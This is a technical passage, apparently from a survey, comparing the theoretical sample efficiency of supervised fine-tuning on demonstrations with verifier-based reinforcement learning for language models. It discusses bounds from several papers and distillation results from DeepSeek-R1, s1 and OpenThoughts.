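The model that always earns 50 meets the anti-concentration condition only trivially, because no nearby expert does better. The theorem is meant for models like the one that earns 80 or 20, whose rewards vary widely and which produces plenty of good attempts to learn from. The last model also produces good attempts, but a learner would need about a hundred samples to see one.

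### Why demonstrations leave the expert uncertain

Setlur and colleagues prove that for any demonstration-only method, some expert and reward exist for which the trained model falls short of the expert by at least the order of

$$\tilde{\sigma}_e \sqrt{\frac{\log |\Pi'|}{n}}$$

where σ̃_e is the expert's median heterogeneity across problems and Π′ is a set of experts that could plausibly have written the demonstrations. If heterogeneity is of order H, the shortfall is of order H/√n.

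The √n comes from the difficulty of estimating a proportion. If one expert writes fast solutions 50% of the time and another 55%, then in 100 traces the first will write about 50, give or take 5, so a count of 55 hardly distinguishes them. With 10,000 traces, the counts would be around 5,000 and 5,500, with a margin of error of only about 50, so the difference would be obvious. But an expert that is fast 50.5% of the time would still be hard to tell from the first one. After n traces, the learner remains uncertain about the proportion by roughly 1/√n, and if fast and slow solutions differ in reward by something like H, that uncertainty lowers its reward by about H/√n.

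The learner can't ignore the exact proportion and always write fast solutions, because the proof hides which solutions are fast. It divides the problems into groups and gives each group one of two possible rewards. Under the original reward, every trace reaches the solution within the first H/2 tokens, and the expert slightly favors the traces that get there soonest. The alternative reward reverses the timing. A trace that reached the solution at token 10 out of 100 now reaches it at about token 90, and the expert doesn't have the slight preference.

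The learner gets the tokens but never the reward, so its only evidence is any slight bias in the demonstrations. The proof makes this bias too small to detect reliably from n traces. A result from coding theory then gives a large set of candidate experts, any two of which differ on at least a quarter of the groups, so choosing the wrong candidate hurts performance on many problems.

This argument builds on a bound from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), whose proof used a single prompt or let the mix of prompts change. The paper also proves much faster rates for deterministic experts.

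### Why reward labels give a faster rate

The verifier-based learner gets n attempts sampled from the base model, each labelled with its reward, but no demonstrations. It starts with a list R of possible reward functions and discards those that fit the labels badly. It then looks for the model with the highest guaranteed reward, meaning the average reward under whichever remaining function is least favourable to that model.

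This last step is a form of pessimism, and it protects against reward hacking. Suppose a familiar solution scores 60 under all the remaining functions, while a strange one scores 90 under some and 0 under others. The algorithm chooses the familiar solution, whereas a learner that relied on a single function might choose the strange one because of an error in that function.

Labels quickly rule out wrong reward functions. A function that is wrong on 1% of the base model's attempts has only about a 0.004% chance of agreeing with 1,000 labels. After n labels, the remaining functions are likely to be wrong on no more than about log|R|/n of attempts, and each mistake loses at most H points. The verifier's average error is therefore about H log|R|/n. Halving this error takes twice as many labels, whereas halving the demonstration learner's uncertainty takes four times as many demonstrations.

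That error applies to the base model's own attempts, and the trained model will write different ones. Anti-concentration limits the damage. Imagine a model that writes only those attempts of the base model that clear the threshold, in their original proportions. It does at least as well as the best nearby expert, and it writes no trace more than 1/c times as often as the base model does. The verifier's errors can therefore grow by a factor of at most 1/c. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most of the order of

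$$\frac{H \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{c_0\, n}$$

where c₀ is the smallest value of c on any problem. For the base model that earns 80 or 20, the factor is 2. For the one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, it is 100.

A good verifier doesn't guarantee a good model. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) uses a verifier to choose among proposed actions and cites the contrast between σ/√n and H/n as motivation. But the H/n it cites is the verifier's average prediction error, and without good coverage, a small average error doesn't ensure that the highest-scoring action is a good one.

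### What happens as data grows

With every constant set to 1 and heterogeneity equal to H, the two bounds are H/√n for demonstrations and H/n for the verifier.

| H | n | Shortfall with demonstrations | Shortfall with verifier | Ratio | Difference | Difference as share of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 64 | 1 | 64 | 63 | 1.5% |
| 4,096 | 16,384 | 32 | 0.25 | 128 | 31.75 | 0.8% |
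| 4,096 | 65,536 | 16 | 0.06 | 256 | 15.94 | 0.4% |
| 16,384 | 16,384 | 128 | 1 | 128 | 127 | 0.8% |
| 65,536 | 65,536 | 256 | 1 | 256 | 255 | 0.4% |

At a fixed H of 4,096, sixteen times more data makes the ratio four times larger and the difference about four times smaller. Both methods are approaching the expert's performance, and the verifier-based one is already very close. The number of demonstrations needed to match the verifier-based method grows even faster than the ratio. Matching n labelled attempts takes n² demonstrations, which is nearly 17 million for 4,096 attempts.

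The ratio grows with data in general, but the absolute difference in reward grows only if the model's token budget, H, grows as well. If n = H, the demonstration shortfall is √H, the verifier's shortfall stays at 1, and the difference rises from 63 to 255 as H goes from 4,096 to 65,536.

Even then, the difference shrinks as a share of the maximum reward. A lead of 63 points out of 4,096 is equivalent to solving about 1.5% more of the problems immediately, and a lead of 255 out of 65,536 to solving about 0.4% more. The MATH experiment measured accuracy, which is already a share of a fixed maximum, so its widening gap is a larger effect than the theorem guarantees. Something other than the theorem's mechanism may well have contributed to it.

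The fixed-budget experiments seem to conflict with the table, because reinforcement learning on the puzzle improved faster than SFT as data grew. The likely explanation is that the constants aren't 1. Suppose the list R contains a million reward functions, so log|R| is 13.8, and c₀ is 0.2. The verifier's bound is then 69H/n. If the actual shortfalls followed the bounds, the results at H = 4,096 would be as follows.

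| n | Shortfall with demonstrations | Shortfall with verifier | Verifier's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 128 | 276 | −148 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 69 | −5 |
| 16,384 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 262,144 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

The verifier-based method starts behind and takes the lead at about 4,800 items. Its lead is largest at about 19,000 items, and it then slowly loses it. An experiment that stopped at 16,384 items would show a steadily widening gap. The GSM8K results fit the early part of this pattern. The measured curves probably stop before the lead would start to shrink, though nobody has shown where that point lies for a real model.

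### The reward for speed

The proof's least realistic assumption concerns what the demonstration learner doesn't know. Every trace in the hard cases reaches the solution under both the original reward and its mirror image, so the learner can lose points only by being slow. If the reward were 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an expert that was always right would earn 1 on every trace, so its heterogeneity and the lower bound would both be zero.

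In practice, developers know that shorter solutions are better, and most demonstrations stop soon after the answer. A developer could therefore keep the shortest of several demonstrations for each problem without checking any of them. The proof excludes this strategy by allowing for a reward under which the solutions that look slow are actually the fast ones, which is an unrealistic uncertainty.

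Setlur and colleagues argue that verifiers must also help solve new problems. As H grows, they reason, the best nearby expert can keep improving only by solving problems it previously failed, so a method that keeps pace with the expert must solve them too. This is a reasonable argument about the verifier-based method, but it doesn't show that demonstrations fail on those problems, because the lower bound comes from cases with no unsolved problems left.

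*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory but also keeps the reward for speed. It lists the ordinary 0/1 reward on the final answer as an open problem. Most RLVR uses that reward, so the theorem doesn't yet cover the standard method.

### Where the heterogeneity comes from

The lower bound depends on how much the expert's solutions vary (σ_e²), while the theorem's condition concerns how much the base model's vary (σ_b²). Setlur and colleagues connect the two by proving that they differ by at most Hσ_b√(κ/2). Because σ_b can't exceed H/2, this can guarantee variation in the expert's solutions only if κ is below 0.5. If the expert is further from the base model than that, its solutions might not vary at all, even if the base model's vary widely.

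In the paper's own example, the base model solves a problem early in about 60% of attempts and never solves it in the rest, however long it continues. Its heterogeneity is about 0.49H, nearly the maximum, but almost all of that comes from the difference between successful and failed attempts. An expert that shows only the correct solutions is at distance 0.67 from the base model. All its solutions are early, so its heterogeneity stays roughly constant as H grows, and the lower bound no longer increases with H.

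The √H growth applies only if successful demonstrations become more spread out as the budget grows. Those in the MATH experiment did, because longer budgets left room for more failed attempts, but ordinary worked solutions may not. Wachi and colleagues measure heterogeneity among successful attempts only. They conclude that it peaks when the token budget is close to the average number of tokens the base model needs to reach a solution, and is low when the budget is much larger. On their analysis, giving a model ever more tokens for the same problems eventually removes the disadvantage of demonstrations. They tested their predictions about reinforcement learning but not this one about SFT.

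### Coverage on every problem

The constant c₀ is a minimum, so the hardest problem in the set determines it. The MATH estimates of c were about 20% for an easy problem and 2.5% for a hard one. With the same list of a million reward functions, the verifier's bound drops below the demonstration bound at about 4,800 items if c₀ is 20%, and at about 305,000 if it is 2.5%. The formal theorem excludes problems the base model never solves.

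Coverage also depends on the token budget. Wachi and colleagues divided the budget by the average number of tokens a model needs to reach a correct solution. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, the chance of an unusually good attempt was negligible when this ratio was below 0.8 and peaked at around 1.2. When they trained models with GRPO at different budgets, accuracy rose sharply as the ratio approached 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5. A model that typically needs 2,000 tokens would thus learn almost nothing with a limit of 1,000 and gain little from a limit above 3,000.

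This supports the role of anti-concentration in the theory, because reinforcement learning did badly where the condition failed. It also means that H can't grow while everything else stays constant, since the value of extra tokens depends on how long the problems take.

### A finite list of rewards, and what counts as an item

The verifier-based algorithm needs a finite list of functions that includes the true reward. A list of a million functions is manageable in theory, but a neural verifier with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, so the bound would exceed the maximum possible reward until the learner had more than 11 billion labels. Trained verifiers generalise from far fewer, so counting functions greatly overstates the number of labels needed. The 1/n rate may still hold in practice,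 but the formula doesn't give a realistic estimate of that number. Searching for the least favourable reward function is also impractical at this scale, and in the puzzle experiment Setlur and colleagues trained a single verifier and penalised drift from the base model.

The formal lower bound is also limited to learners that return one of the candidate experts. This probably matters little, because a learner that compromised between two equally plausible experts would lose about half the difference between them whichever was the true one, which is no better on average than guessing.

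Counting one demonstration as equal to one labelled attempt is more questionable, though it isn't clear which side this favours. If the demonstrations are the base model's own correct solutions and it succeeds 10% of the time, each one takes about ten attempts and ten checks to produce. But a bi-level label requires finding the token at which the model first reached the solution, which Setlur and colleagues do by binary search, using 12 checks for a trace of 4,096 tokens. With constants set to 1, the verifier's advantage in data is a factor of n, so a tenfold change in the work needed per item wouldn't matter for large n. It could easily matter in the range of the second worked example, where the two bounds are close.

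### An earlier comparison in robotics and games

The question of when rewards add something to demonstrations is older than its application to language models. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) addressed it in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed record of actions and their rewards, while behavioural cloning imitates the recorded actions. The largest possible total reward in their analysis is 1. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the upper bounds on the shortfall from the best possible behaviour are

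$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N} \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}$$

where N is the number of recorded steps, |S| is the number of distinct situations, H is the effective length of the task, and C* measures how well the data cover the best behaviour. C* is 1 for perfect demonstrations and rises as coverage gets worse.

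With perfect demonstrations, the rates in Setlur and colleagues' theorem are reversed, with 1/N for cloning and the slower 1/√N for offline reinforcement learning. For 100 situations, a task length of 100 and a million recorded steps, the bounds are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the order of |S|H/N in the worst case, so rewards offer no general advantage here. In this proof, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner's errors come from situations missing from the data.

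If the data is slightly imperfect, with C* at 1.1, the bound for cloning rises to about 5, which guarantees nothing when the maximum reward is 1. The bound for reinforcement learning rises only from 0.11 to 0.12. More data doesn't reduce the first term of the cloning bound, because even an exact copy of an imperfect demonstrator is imperfect. The absolute gap can therefore widen with data even when the task length stays fixed, which the theorem for language models doesn't predict. The two results differ because Setlur and colleagues measure the imitator against its own expert, while Kumar and colleagues measure it against the best possible behaviour.

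Kumar and colleagues also identify a case where rewards help even when demonstrations are nearly perfect. In many tasks, only a few decisions are critical. For example, a robot can approach an object by many routes but has to grasp it precisely. A learner can use rewards to find that most of the approaches are good enough, whereas cloning tries to reproduce the demonstrator's mixture of them. Setlur and colleagues compare this condition to anti-concentration, since both require good options to be reasonably common. They regard their result as stronger because it covers every demonstration-only method, while Kumar and colleagues compare upper bounds.

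The robot experiments used conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that deliberately underestimates future reward, much like the pessimistic step in Setlur and colleagues' algorithm. The datasets for each task were the same size, and the noisy data included failed attempts.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
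| Close a drawer, open another and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an object, open a drawer and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Most of the improvement came from changing the data. Rewards made failures useful, and data that includes failures covers more situations than data with only successes. With expert data, untuned CQL did no better than cloning on two of the three tasks, so access to rewards wasn't enough by itself. CQL with noisy data beat cloning by 59 points on the first task, which takes 40 steps, and by 71 on the last, which takes 80. This fits both theories, which predict a wider gap on longer tasks, but two tasks can't establish how fast the gap widens.

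The formulas don't transfer to language models because they depend on the number of distinct situations, |S|, and every different beginning of a solution is a new situation. Even the number puzzle, with its vocabulary of 31 tokens, has about 800 trillion possible ten-token outputs for a single prompt, so a bound proportional to |S| would be useless for any realistic amount of data.

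## What demonstrations alone can achieve in theory

Although a bound that depends on the number of possible situations is useless for language models, one that depends on the number of candidate models can still work, because a neural network applies the same parameters at every position in a text. Foster and colleagues use such a bound to show that imitation can learn quickly even from very long solutions. Later work proves equally fast rates without assuming anything about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. These results are compatible with the theorem that every demonstration-only method learns slowly, because that theorem assumes a reward for solving problems quickly and demonstrators who don't always do so.

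### Long solutions and compounding errors

Foster and colleagues analyse the ordinary SFT loss. They assume that the expert is one of a finite list Π of candidate models. If the expert always writes the same solution to the same problem, then with probability at least 1 − δ the trained model falls short of it by at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where n is the number of demonstrations and R is the largest total reward a solution can earn. If a correct answer earns 1 whatever its length, R is 1 and the token budget H doesn't appear at all. With a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, the bound is about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, for solutions of 100 tokens or 100,000.

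Older analyses had an extra factor of H because they counted the tokens on which the student differs from the expert and assumed that errors compound. With the same numbers and a limit of H = 4,096 tokens, the older bound is about 7.5, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1.

The new proof counts whole solutions instead. If the student departs from the expert's text on 1% of problems, it loses at most 1% of the maximum reward, no matter how early it departs or how badly it continues. Training with the SFT loss also fits the probabilities of whole solutions, because the log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

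The bound stays independent of length only if the list of candidates doesn't grow with H. It would grow if the model could follow a different rule at every position. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied such tasks and proved that the worst-case shortfall grows with H², even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in situations the learner has reached. A transformer shares its parameters across positions, so it is closer to the case where the list doesn't grow. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the imitator's normalised shortfall stayed flat or fell slightly as episodes got longer. Their small text-generation experiments gave similar but less clear results.

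If the expert's solutions vary, the bound gains a term proportional to √(σ² log|Π|/n), where σ² is the variance of the expert's reward. This term causes the slow H/√n rate. But differences in wording alone don't affect σ², so an expert that is always right has zero variance under a 0/1 reward.

An expert that always writes the same solution also falls outside the theorem of Setlur and colleagues, which requires the expert to stay close to the base model. If the base model gives the expert's exact text a probability p, the chi-squared distance between the expert and the base model is 1/p − 1. Even if p is one in a million, which is high for a solution of a hundred tokens, the distance is almost a million. A teacher model that always picks its most probable next token is an expert of this kind, so the fast rate covers a common way of producing training data.

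The bound's weak point is its assumption that the expert is on the list, since a small student usually can't reproduce a large teacher exactly. The bound also doesn't imply that developers should use only one solution per problem, because it covers only new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Hou and colleagues found that varied solutions helped on other benchmarks.

### Assuming only that correctness is simple

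In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) think that even a finite list of demonstrators is too strong an assumption, because describing how particular students write their solutions takes far more detail than describing what makes a solution correct. They assume only that the rule for correctness belongs to a known list R, and they let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. They treat a complete solution as a single choice, which loses nothing for language models because the result of adding a token to a text is not random.

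When the demonstrations are always correct, assuming a short list of possible rules is weaker than assuming a short list of possible demonstrators. We can turn any list of demonstrators into a list of rules that is at most as long by defining, for each demonstrator, a rule that accepts whatever that demonstrator might write. But a single rule that accepts two answers to every question allows infinitely many demonstrators, which differ in how often they give each answer.

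Under this weaker assumption, maximising likelihood can fail. In the first construction, the only possible answers are 0 and 1. A strict rule accepts only 0, and a lenient rule accepts both. The strict rule is the true one, so every demonstration has the answer 0, but the lenient rule also fits the data. A model that answers 0 on every training question achieves the maximum likelihood, whatever it answers on other questions. It could answer 1 on those, as the lenient rule permits. If 1,000 demonstrations come from a pool of 100,000 equally common questions, a model with the highest possible likelihood can be wrong on 99% of the pool.

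Maximum likelihood can still fail when each rule has just one model, which spreads its probability evenly over the answers that the rule accepts. The second construction shows this with a single question. One rule accepts 100 answers, the other accepts 101, and they share only one. The rule with 101 answers is the true one, and the demonstrator always writes the shared answer. The model for the wrong rule gives that answer a probability of 1/100, and the model for the true rule gives it 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the wrong rule after any number of demonstrations, and the resulting model is right 1% of the time.

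These constructions show that a simple rule for correctness isn't enough to guarantee that likelihood training works. Its success must also depend on something else, such as what the network learned in pre-training. But the constructions don't show that SFT fails on real language models. In the first, the bad model is only one of many with the same likelihood, and a network that had seen a thousand zeros would almost certainly output another zero. In the second, an ordinary language model could put all its probability on the demonstrated answer.

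### A learner that never sees a reward

Joshi and colleagues then give a method that does work under their assumption. It starts with a weight of 1 on every candidate rule. For each question, it chooses the answer whose accepting rules have the largest total weight. It then sees a demonstration and updates the weights:

- A rule that rejects the demonstration drops to zero.
- A rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer doubles.
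- A rule that accepts both keeps its weight.

Suppose the answer to a question is eight fifths, and there are four candidate rules for how to write it. Two accept only decimals here but disagree with each other on other questions. The true rule accepts only fractions.

| Rule | Weight before | Accepts 1.6 | Accepts 8/5 | Weight after the demonstration "8/5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals only, version A | 1 | Yes | No | 0 |
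| Decimals only, version B | 1 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Either form | 1 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Fractions only (true) | 1 | No | Yes | 2 |

The learner answers 1.6 because that answer has a weight of 3, while 8/5 has a weight of 2. This is a mistake, but the learner can't tell, because the demonstration might just show another correct answer. On the next question of this kind, fractions have a weight of 3 and decimals have a weight of 1, so the learner writes a fraction.

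The total weight never rises, because the learner chooses the answer with the most weight behind it. The rules that accept only that answer drop to zero, and they weighed at least as much as the rules that accept only the demonstration, which double. The true rule's weight never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2 to the power M, which can't exceed the starting total of |R|, so the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. With a million candidate rules, that is at most 19 mistakes, however many questions follow. Without the doubling step, a majority vote among the surviving rules can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|.

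To answer new questions, the method saves its weights at each step of training and picks one of the saved versions at random for each question. With m demonstrations, all of them correct, its accuracy falls short of perfect by at most

$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal{R}| + 12\log(2/\delta)}{m}$$

which is about 2.8 percentage points for a million rules, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%. The 1/m rate matches that of the verifier-based learner in the theorem of Setlur and colleagues. It also needs no anti-concentration condition, because the demonstrator supplies the good solutions that the base model would otherwise have to find.

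### Imperfect demonstrators and a second answer

The fast rate requires demonstrations that earn the highest possible reward. If the demonstrator's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is Δ below the best possible, the bound gains a term of order √(Δ log|R|/m).

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that a learner that gives one answer per question can't avoid this slowdown in general. It can need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations to come within ε of an imperfect demonstrator's reward. A learner that gives two or more answers, and gets credit for the best of them, needs only on the order of 1/ε, no matter how poor the demonstrator is.

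The paper's example has one question and two possible answers, a and b. Only one is correct, and the demonstrator gives it with probability ½ + 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the demonstrator is right 52% of the time, and the learner has to be right at least 51% of the time. Answering a and b equally often gives only 50%, so the learner has to work out which answer the demonstrator gives slightly more often.

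If a is correct, 100 demonstrations contain about 52 a's, with a standard deviation of 5, so they provide almost no evidence about which answer is correct. In 2,500 demonstrations there are about 1,300 a's, with a standard deviation of 25, which is two standard deviations above an even split. At ε = 0.001, the same confidence requires 250,000 demonstrations. A learner that can give two answers can give both and always include the correct one, without any demonstrations.

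For larger problems, the method chooses each further answer to satisfy the rules with the most total weight among those its earlier answers don't satisfy. More answers also reduce the number of demonstrations needed, because the part of the bound that depends on the number of rules is inversely proportional to log k for k answers. Going from 2 answers to 16 divides that part by four. Chakraborty and Ma show that this reduction can disappear if one model must do well under every candidate rule at once, but the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains.

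The comparison favours the learner, whose best answer out of several is set against the demonstrator's single answer. Someone must still recognise which answer is correct. In the two-answer example, a user who can't tell a from b gains nothing from seeing both. The result therefore needs no verifier during training but assumes a perfect one at test time. Chakraborty and Ma leave open the effect of an imperfect verifier.

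The slow rate for single answers also describes what happens with unlucky training sets. In the example, a learner that copies one demonstration chosen at random is right 52% of the time on average over possible training sets, the same as the demonstrator. But with any particular training set, it is either always right or always wrong. Rajaraman and colleagues average over training sets, and in their setting imitation keeps a rate of about 1/N for N demonstrations, even when the expert acts randomly.

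### Why the fast and slow results are compatible

In Setlur and colleagues' theorem, the expert always reaches the right answer but sometimes does so slowly. It is therefore a perfect demonstrator under a 0/1 reward, but not under the bi-level reward, which also depends on speed.

The expert from the earlier example, with H = 100, earns 80 points on three quarters of its attempts and 20 on the rest, for an average of 65. If no solution can earn more than 80, that average is 15 points below the best possible, so Δ is 0.15. With a million candidate rules, 10,000 demonstrations and constants set to 1, the bound of Joshi and colleagues gives the following shortfalls.

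| Reward | Δ | Fast term, log\|R\|/m | Slow term, √(Δ log\|R\|/m) | Total, as a share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1 for a correct answer | 0 | 0.14% | 0 | 0.14% |
| Bi-level, more for early answers | 0.15 | 0.14% | 1.44% | 1.58% |

The demonstrations are identical in both rows. Converted back into points, the slow term is H√(Δ log|R|/m), which depends on H and the number of demonstrations in the same way as the H/√n lower bound. Neither paper makes this comparison, but it is an inference that follows quite directly from their definitions. Any expert whose reward varies on the same question must be imperfect, because some of its solutions earn less than others. Learning from demonstrations is therefore slow when the demonstrator's solutions to the same question vary in ways that affect the reward.

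The lower bound applies only to learners that return one of the candidate experts, and this restriction may also matter more than the two-expert case suggests. Suppose there are 100 groups of problems with 100 demonstrations each, and the expert writes fast solutions 55% of the time. A learner that copies the observed frequency in each group will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, but the errors go in both directions and mostly cancel, so the average across groups is off by only about half a point. If the learner can apply each group's pattern to new problems, it should lose much less than one that has to pick a single candidate expert. This is also an inference, and nobody seems to have worked out how much of the lower bound still holds for learners of this kind.

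### When checking is simpler than answering

If demonstrations can do this well in theory, it is less obvious why reinforcement learning should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines this question mainly for preference pairs. A developer can train the model directly on the pairs, for instance with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other. Or the developer can train a reward model on the pairs and use it to score new samples during reinforcement learning.

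In principle, training a reward model on preference pairs and then using reinforcement learning should add nothing over training on the pairs directly. The reward model contains only information from the pairs, and the new samples come from the language model, so neither adds human judgement. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same model if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of preferences. If the reward for an output is its log-probability under some model π, reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied outputs has its optimum at π, so it leads back to the model that direct training would have found.

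This argument applies to a reward model trained on the same data, but not to a program that compares new rollouts with a reference answer absent from the demonstrations, because that program supplies new information. RLVR with such a checker can therefore have an advantage without contradicting the theorem.

Even without new information, the indirect route did better in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, which are small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. For the indirect route, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model and trained on the best and worst. Both routes used DPO with the same starting model and settings, so only the training pairs differed. The indirect route won more often with OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for sampling hardly changed its results, which suggests the advantage didn't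 come simply from having more samples.

Their preferred explanation is that checking an answer can be simpler to learn than producing one. In a maze, a learner can infer from a few examples that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To learn the routes directly, it would need examples of which way to turn at every junction. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then finds outputs that satisfy it. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the summarising model chose among its summaries almost as well as one of equal size.

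If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when checking is as hard as answering. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, and the indirect route gained at most about one percentage point. They also tested it with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written reference. A checker would have to know the reference to predict that score, and the indirect route gained nothing.

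Both results fit the prediction, but each has another plausible explanation. Two-word summaries leave little room for any method to improve. A reward model can't learn to predict overlap with references it has never seen, so its scores on new posts would be unreliable, and almost any theory would predict no gain from training on those scores.

The indirect route led by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points as the number of preference pairs grew, which doesn't match the view that verifiers win by an increasing margin. Swamy and colleagues expect the lead to disappear with unlimited data, because enough examples would teach the model everything the simple rule implies. They think this would take far more data than they had for summarisation. Setlur and colleagues predict a widening gap without assuming that checking is easier to learn, so their prediction has to rest on the properties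 of the base model.

The method of Joshi and colleagues starts from much the same idea, that a rule for correctness can be simpler than a way of answering. It keeps a set of possible verifiers and looks for answers that satisfy them, which requires no correctness labels. So if checking is simpler than answering, that is a reason to learn a verifier, but not necessarily to collect correctness judgements instead of demonstrations.

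### Which of these methods can run at scale

Foster and colleagues analyse ordinary SFT, which developers already run on the largest models. Swamy and colleagues study two-stage training, which is also practical and widely used.

The methods of Joshi and colleagues and Chakraborty and Ma aren't practical for language models yet. They store a separate weight for every candidate rule, which is impossible if the candidates include every rule a large neural network could represent. For each question, they also have to find the highest-scoring answer among all possible texts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that simplified versions might work, but leave open which rules to include and how to use the knowledge already in a pre-trained model. The closest practical method is adversarial imitation, which trains one network to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own answers and uses that network's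 output as the reward.

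## The case for imitating strong teachers

The imitation that developers use at scale is simpler than any of these methods. A strong reasoning model writes out solutions, known as traces, and SFT trains a smaller model to reproduce them. People who favour this approach say that once a strong teacher exists, copying it produces a better small model than reinforcement learning does, with much less computation. The evidence for this is good, but the best-documented teachers learned to reason with the help of a verifier.

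### One base model, trained both ways

The best-known comparison comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on math, programming and science problems, and another with SFT alone on 800,000 samples generated by R1. The table gives accuracy with one attempt per problem. MATH-500 is a 500-problem sample of MATH, GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

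| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation. Its early attempts with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Another run, on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. But a distilled Qwen model of the same size scored 55.5%.

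The 32B comparison holds only the base model fixed. R1 has about twenty times as many parameters as the student, and the two copies differed in both data and computation. The comparison also includes only one data size per method, so it can't show a trend with data size. DeepSeek didn't apply reinforcement learning to the distilled models, though it expected this to improve them substantially.

The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Setlur and colleagues, because R1 is probably much further from the 32B base model than an expert can be under the theorem's assumptions. Supporters of imitation can fairly reply that the theorem is therefore less relevant to how developers use demonstrations.

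### From a thousand traces to a million

Imitation can also work with very little data. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a trace for each. They removed badly formatted items and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They then picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours.

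The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. With budget forcing, which adds the word "Wait" when the model tries to stop reasoning, it reached 56.7%, close to Gemini's 60.0%. Choosing the 1,000 questions at random, or by trace length or diversity alone, lowered the AIME score by around 30 points on average.

Training on all 59,000 traces brought no substantial gain over training on the selected 1,000. This is weak evidence that imitation stops benefiting from more data almost immediately, because a Qwen model could already solve more than half of the well-formatted questions in the full pool. Much of the added data therefore offered little to learn.

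Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that tiny sets like this work only when the skill is already within the base model's reach. That seems likely, since a thousand examples can't teach much mathematics. It would also mean the benefit of further data depends on whether the new traces demonstrate anything the model can't already do.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, list results for the s1 questions with traces from other teachers. With R1 as the teacher, there are scores for 32-billion-parameter Qwen models at three data sizes:

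| Traces from R1 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (s1 questions) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 63.6% |
| 17,000 (Bespoke-32B) | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| 800,000 (DeepSeek's own student) | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Only the AIME score improved with more data. The table is a rough guide, because the questions differ between rows and one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points.

Guha and colleagues' own experiments are more controlled. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, most with 31,600 examples each, to find a good recipe, and then applied it to 1.2 million examples. Their student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and their final teacher was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The results below are for different amounts of data from this final set.

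| Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 70.8% | 24.6% | 36.2% |
| 12,000 | 34.0% | 84.0% | 45.6% | 40.7% |
| 100,000 | 54.3% | 89.0% | 51.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.2 million | 69.0% | 90.0% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

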